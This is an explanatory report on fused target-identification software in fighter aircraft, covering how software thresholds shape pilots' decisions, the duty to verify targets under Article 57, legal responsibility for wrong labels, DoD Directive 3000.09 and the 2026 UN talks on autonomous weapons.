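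The pilot's choice can depend on a threshold that engineers set in the software. Suppose the software calculates a 97% chance that a contact is hostile, and the pilot fires at contacts shown as red diamonds but not at those shown as yellow squares. If the engineers set the threshold for a red diamond at 95%, the pilot attacks, but if they set it at 99%, the contact appears as a yellow square and the pilot holds fire. The aircraft, the evidence and the pilot's habits are the same in both cases, so the engineers' choice of threshold determines whether the pilot fires.

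This argument could also imply that the author of a written rule of engagement makes every decision under it, since changing the rule could change whether a pilot fires. Few people think that. But a pilot can read a written rule and recognise a case it doesn't fit, which isn't possible with a hidden threshold.

### The case for comparing pilots with and without fusion

Both arguments are about who controls the attack, but a friendly pilot nearby may care more about which arrangement is least likely to kill them. On this view, fusion deserves support if it helps people tell friend from foe better, even if they understand less of the process.

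People in full control of an attack have made serious errors in some well-known cases. The two F-15 pilots in 1994 controlled every step of the attack and saw the Black Hawks with their own eyes, but misidentified them. In 1988 the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's system correctly recorded that the aircraft was climbing, but members of the crew misread the data and reported that it was descending toward them.

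Better evidence can also give a pilot more choice. Unaided pilots make more of the decision themselves, but with much less information. A pilot who knows only that an unidentified aircraft is approaching may have to shoot, flee or fly dangerously close to look. If software can establish from 80 kilometres away that the aircraft is an airliner, the pilot can leave it alone.

But the comparison with unaided pilots sets a low standard, since even older fighters now have datalinks and many have some form of fusion. A more useful comparison would include a fused display that shows the pilot when sources conflict. If pilots made fewer mistakes with that display than with one that hides conflicts, the advantage of fusion over separate screens would not justify hiding them.

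### Whether approval without checking is a decision

People who disagree about how much control the pilot has often have different ideas of what a decision requires. Those who think the pilot still decides point out that other professionals act on results they can't reproduce. A surgeon, for example, may operate because a laboratory has found cancer in a sample. But the surgeon can usually ask for a second test, while a pilot with 30 seconds and no independent evidence may not be able to check the system's result.

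How often pilots refuse to attack does not show how much judgement they add about a target's identity. Suppose the software marks 1,000 contacts as hostile with red diamonds, ten of them wrongly, and two pilots each refuse to attack 20, or 2%. The first pilot refuses at random, which adds no judgement and would catch on average only 0.2 of the ten mistakes. The second refuses when something doesn't fit, and catches eight of the mistakes while wrongly refusing to attack 12 real enemies.

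An air force could test whether its pilots catch wrong labels by including some in trials. If pilots reject wrong and correct labels equally often, their approval gives little protection against wrong labels. The experiments on false prompts give some reason to expect that pilots would do poorly, though nobody has published such a test with F-35 pilots.

Pilots probably still decide whether to attack now, wait or leave, but they largely rely on someone else's judgment that the aircraft is an enemy, unless they have evidence of their own and time to use it. Choosing to attack is a real decision even if the pilot can't check the identification.

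### Whether mistakes fall overall

Even if a fused label is more accurate, it could lead to more mistaken attacks if pilots attack more often because of it. In the earlier illustration, a crew with separate instruments acted on a wrong identification 2.5% of the time, and a pilot with a fused display 0.9% of the time. The expected number of mistakes would be 2.5 in 100 attacks with separate instruments, but 3.6 if the fused display led to 400 attacks. With these figures, fusion reduces the total number of mistakes only if it leads to fewer than about 2.8 times as many attacks.

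The relevant number depends on the purpose of the comparison. The fused display is still much safer per attack and may also be safer per enemy destroyed. More attacks early in a war could also shorten the war. The total number of mistaken attacks matters more for civilian passengers or friendly crews flying through the area.

Neither side can settle this with public data, because air forces don't publish how often pilots target the wrong aircraft.

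### The duty to verify a target

The main treaty rule is Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions. People who plan or decide on an attack must "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are military and not civilian. They must also cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target isn't military. The United States has signed but never ratified the protocol, but it accepts a duty to take feasible precautions. The ICRC regards the duty to verify as customary law, which binds states even if they haven't joined the treaty.

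The rule applies a little less clearly to air-to-air combat. For military operations in the air, the same article requires "all reasonable precautions" to avoid civilian losses, which the ICRC's commentary treats as slightly less demanding than "everything feasible". A non-binding manual on air and missile warfare, completed by a group of experts in 2009, sets a stricter standard. Under the manual, forces should take all feasible precautions to verify that an aircraft in flight is a military objective before attacking it, using the best means available in the circumstances. A fusion engine combines much of the evidence the manual lists as relevant, which includes visual identification, radar and infrared signatures, electronic emissions, identification codes, flight path and air traffic control information.

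When Britain ratified the protocol, it declared that "feasible" means what is practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including military ones. A pilot can therefore do less checking when an incoming fighter may fire within seconds than when a slow aircraft threatens nobody. The law also doesn't set a minimum percentage for a software threshold.

Better equipment can increase what the law requires a pilot to do to verify a target. In 2000, a committee advising the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia reviewed NATO's bombing campaign and described the duty to verify targets as high but not absolute. It wrote that commanders must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify targets properly, but it left commanders and aircrew some discretion over which means to use. On that reasoning, a pilot who has doubts, time and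 a control that shows each sensor's tracks may have to use that control. A pilot couldn't have the same obligation in an older aircraft that lacks it.

If the display gives the pilot no way to check a label, other people may still have a duty to check it. Article 57 covers those who plan an attack as well as those who carry it out. Commanders who approve an identification rule may therefore have to make sure that it works before pilots rely on it. States that have joined the protocol must also review the legality of new weapons under Article 36. Such a review could examine how often a classifier mistakes airliners for military aircraft. Lawyers may disagree, however, about whether a software update counts as a new weapon.

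Article 57 gives friendly forces little protection, because its purpose is to protect civilians. Commanders mainly use rules of engagement, airspace procedures and training to prevent friendly fire. An identification system could therefore pass a legal review focused on civilians and still be bad at recognising an ally's fighter.

### Who answers for a wrong label

Suppose that a specialist enters a friendly radar in the mission data file as an enemy type, hurried testers miss the mistake, and a pilot shoots down an airliner or an ally. Many people contributed, but it may be hard to hold any of them legally responsible. The war crime of attacking civilians requires intent. The specialist didn't intend any attack, and a pilot who honestly believed that the target was an enemy fighter would normally lack the intent to attack civilians.

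The state's responsibility is clearer. Under Article 91 of the protocol, a party to a conflict is responsible for everything that members of its armed forces do. It may have to pay compensation, but the article doesn't establish which person or company should have prevented the mistake.

Victims may get little help from the courts. Relatives of people killed on the Iranian airliner sued the US government and companies involved in building the Aegis combat system. In 1992, in *Koohi v. United States*, a federal appeals court upheld the dismissal of their case, reasoning that the law bars such claims over combat in wartime. Similar reasoning would probably protect the manufacturer of identification software that a US pilot used in war.

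Armed forces can still punish their own members, and they tend to look first at those closest to the weapon. The captain of the Gettysburg lost his post, although faulty IFF equipment had helped to mislead his crew. Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies automation, calls this a moral crumple zone. The human operator takes the blame for a failure of the whole system, much as the front of a car absorbs the force of a crash.

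According to the Council on Foreign Relations commentary *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, President Trump's June 2026 AI memorandum makes the military chain of command, rather than outside regulators, accountable for how AI is used. This gives commanders a reason to care about how well their systems work. But if they blame only the last person in the chain, they will learn little about bad libraries and thresholds.

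Investigators could divide responsibility more fairly if aircraft recorded, for each shot, what the pilot saw, what evidence the software used, which version of the mission data file was loaded, and whether a different identity for the target had been nearly as likely. Without these records, they may be able to prove only that the pilot chose to fire.

### What US policy requires

The main US policy on autonomous weapons is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. A semi-autonomous system is meant to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected.

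Identification aids in a fighter appear to count as semi-autonomous functions under the directive, which covers armed aircraft with people on board. Its definition of semi-autonomous systems includes software that tracks and identifies potential targets, draws an operator's attention to them, ranks selected targets or times the shot, as long as the operator keeps control over which targets to engage. The F-35's fusion engine and ROE assistant fit that description, and so would a recommendation to fire like Centaur's if a US aircraft used it.

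This classification matters because fully autonomous weapons generally need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before they enter service, while semi-autonomous weapons don't. Semi-autonomous weapons must still allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and undergo realistic tests against opponents who adapt. Their displays must be easy for trained operators to understand and give clear feedback on the system's status.

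The directive does not clearly oblige a manufacturer to show a pilot why a particular track is red. Feedback on "system status" could mean only that the radar is working. The directive also calls for technologies and data sources that can be audited by and explained to "relevant personnel", but those people could be engineers on the ground.

The directive sets stricter requirements for testing. After a system's initial operational tests, the department must test further changes to check that they haven't weakened critical safety features. A classifier that engineers retrain between flights, as in Project Overwatch, would seem to need such a check if it entered service. The directive's definition of an unintended engagement is also broad enough to cover friendly fire, which Article 57 mostly doesn't address. Faulty interaction between people and machines counts as a possible cause of failure,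 so the fact that a pilot pulled the trigger doesn't settle what caused an unintended engagement.

The directive excludes unarmed platforms and systems that aren't weapon systems. It seems to cover software on a fighter that labels a contact hostile, but it may not cover software on an unarmed radar aircraft that sends the fighter the same label, even though that label could lead to the same shot. *Defining Autonomy*, from the American research centre CSIS, proposes treating the whole kill chain, the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. That would help close the gap, but it could also bring a huge number of ordinary military computers under weapons policy.

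Whether an uncrewed aircraft is an autonomous weapon depends on how specific its orders are. Under the directive, "a particular flight of enemy aircraft" is a specific group, so an uncrewed aircraft that attacks only the four fighters its supervisor picked out could be semi-autonomous. A type of aircraft is not a specific group, so an uncrewed aircraft ordered to attack any Su-35 it found would be selecting its own targets.

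These provisions may have changed. Trump ordered an update of the directive within 90 days, or by early September, and a review every year after that, according to the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* of 5 June 2026. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, a July commentary in Just Security, argues that people routinely confuse the categories and that the update should tighten them. The department must tell Congress about changes to the directive within 30 days, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. Congress has also legislated on notification when officials waive the directive's requirements, according to AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061*.

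Other US guidance already anticipates a smaller human role. *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report published by NDTV, describes targeting doctrine that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. The doctrine describes future systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it, whereas people start the action now. It also raises the possibility that the speed of future war will require fully autonomous systems. A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That needn't contradict the doctrine, because the official was describing current practice rather than possible future systems.

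In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) argues for "meaningful human control", which sounds like a stronger standard than the directive's "appropriate" judgement. Neither phrase specifies how much a pilot must be able to check, so the same approval could meet or fail either standard depending on who interprets the wording.

A policy also has little effect if development teams don't follow it. In October 2026 GAO published a survey of officials from ten Pentagon AI projects, some of which identify targets automatically. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), four of the officials said their projects' requirements weren't aligned with the department's principles for responsible AI. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems in service. Ten projects out of more than 300 can't represent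 the whole department, and some were at an early stage. But monitoring is especially important for identification software, because its accuracy can fall when an enemy changes radar modes.

### The UN talks and decision-support systems

Countries have spent more than a decade discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. An expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, according to a UN transcript. The group had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

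The treaty's Seventh Review Conference ended in Geneva early on 21 November 2026 without agreeing to negotiate a binding treaty. Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026) reports that countries gave the expert group two more years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal form. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said a binding agreement was still possible. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear negotiating mandate, pointing out that 163 states had supported negotiations in a General Assembly committee the month before.

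The convention works by consensus, so even a large majority can't overrule a few opponents. About 100 countries at the conference wanted binding rules fairly soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the proposed approach, according to Khaama Press's *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, citing Reuters. All three have advanced air forces, and a treaty without them would leave out many of the aircraft most likely to carry such software.

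Even a strong treaty on autonomous weapons might not cover an F-35 that marks a contact as hostile with a red diamond on the pilot's display. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) explains that the debate concerns weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention in either step. That description would not normally include an aircraft whose pilot approves each target, even if the pilot could check very little. A rule that required only that a person approve the attack could even encourage designers to add a button that people press without thinking.

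The ICRC addresses this gap by treating decision-support systems as a separate problem. It accepts that they could help people protect civilians by bringing more information together, and it doesn't seek to ban them. It says they should support the human judgements required by law, not replace them, and has warned that speed and automation bias can reduce a person's role to approving whatever the system produces. In a fighter, following this advice would mean giving the pilot the means and time to check a label against other evidence. The ICRC's recommendations don't bind air forces, but pilots already have a duty to verify a target, even when the label comes from software.
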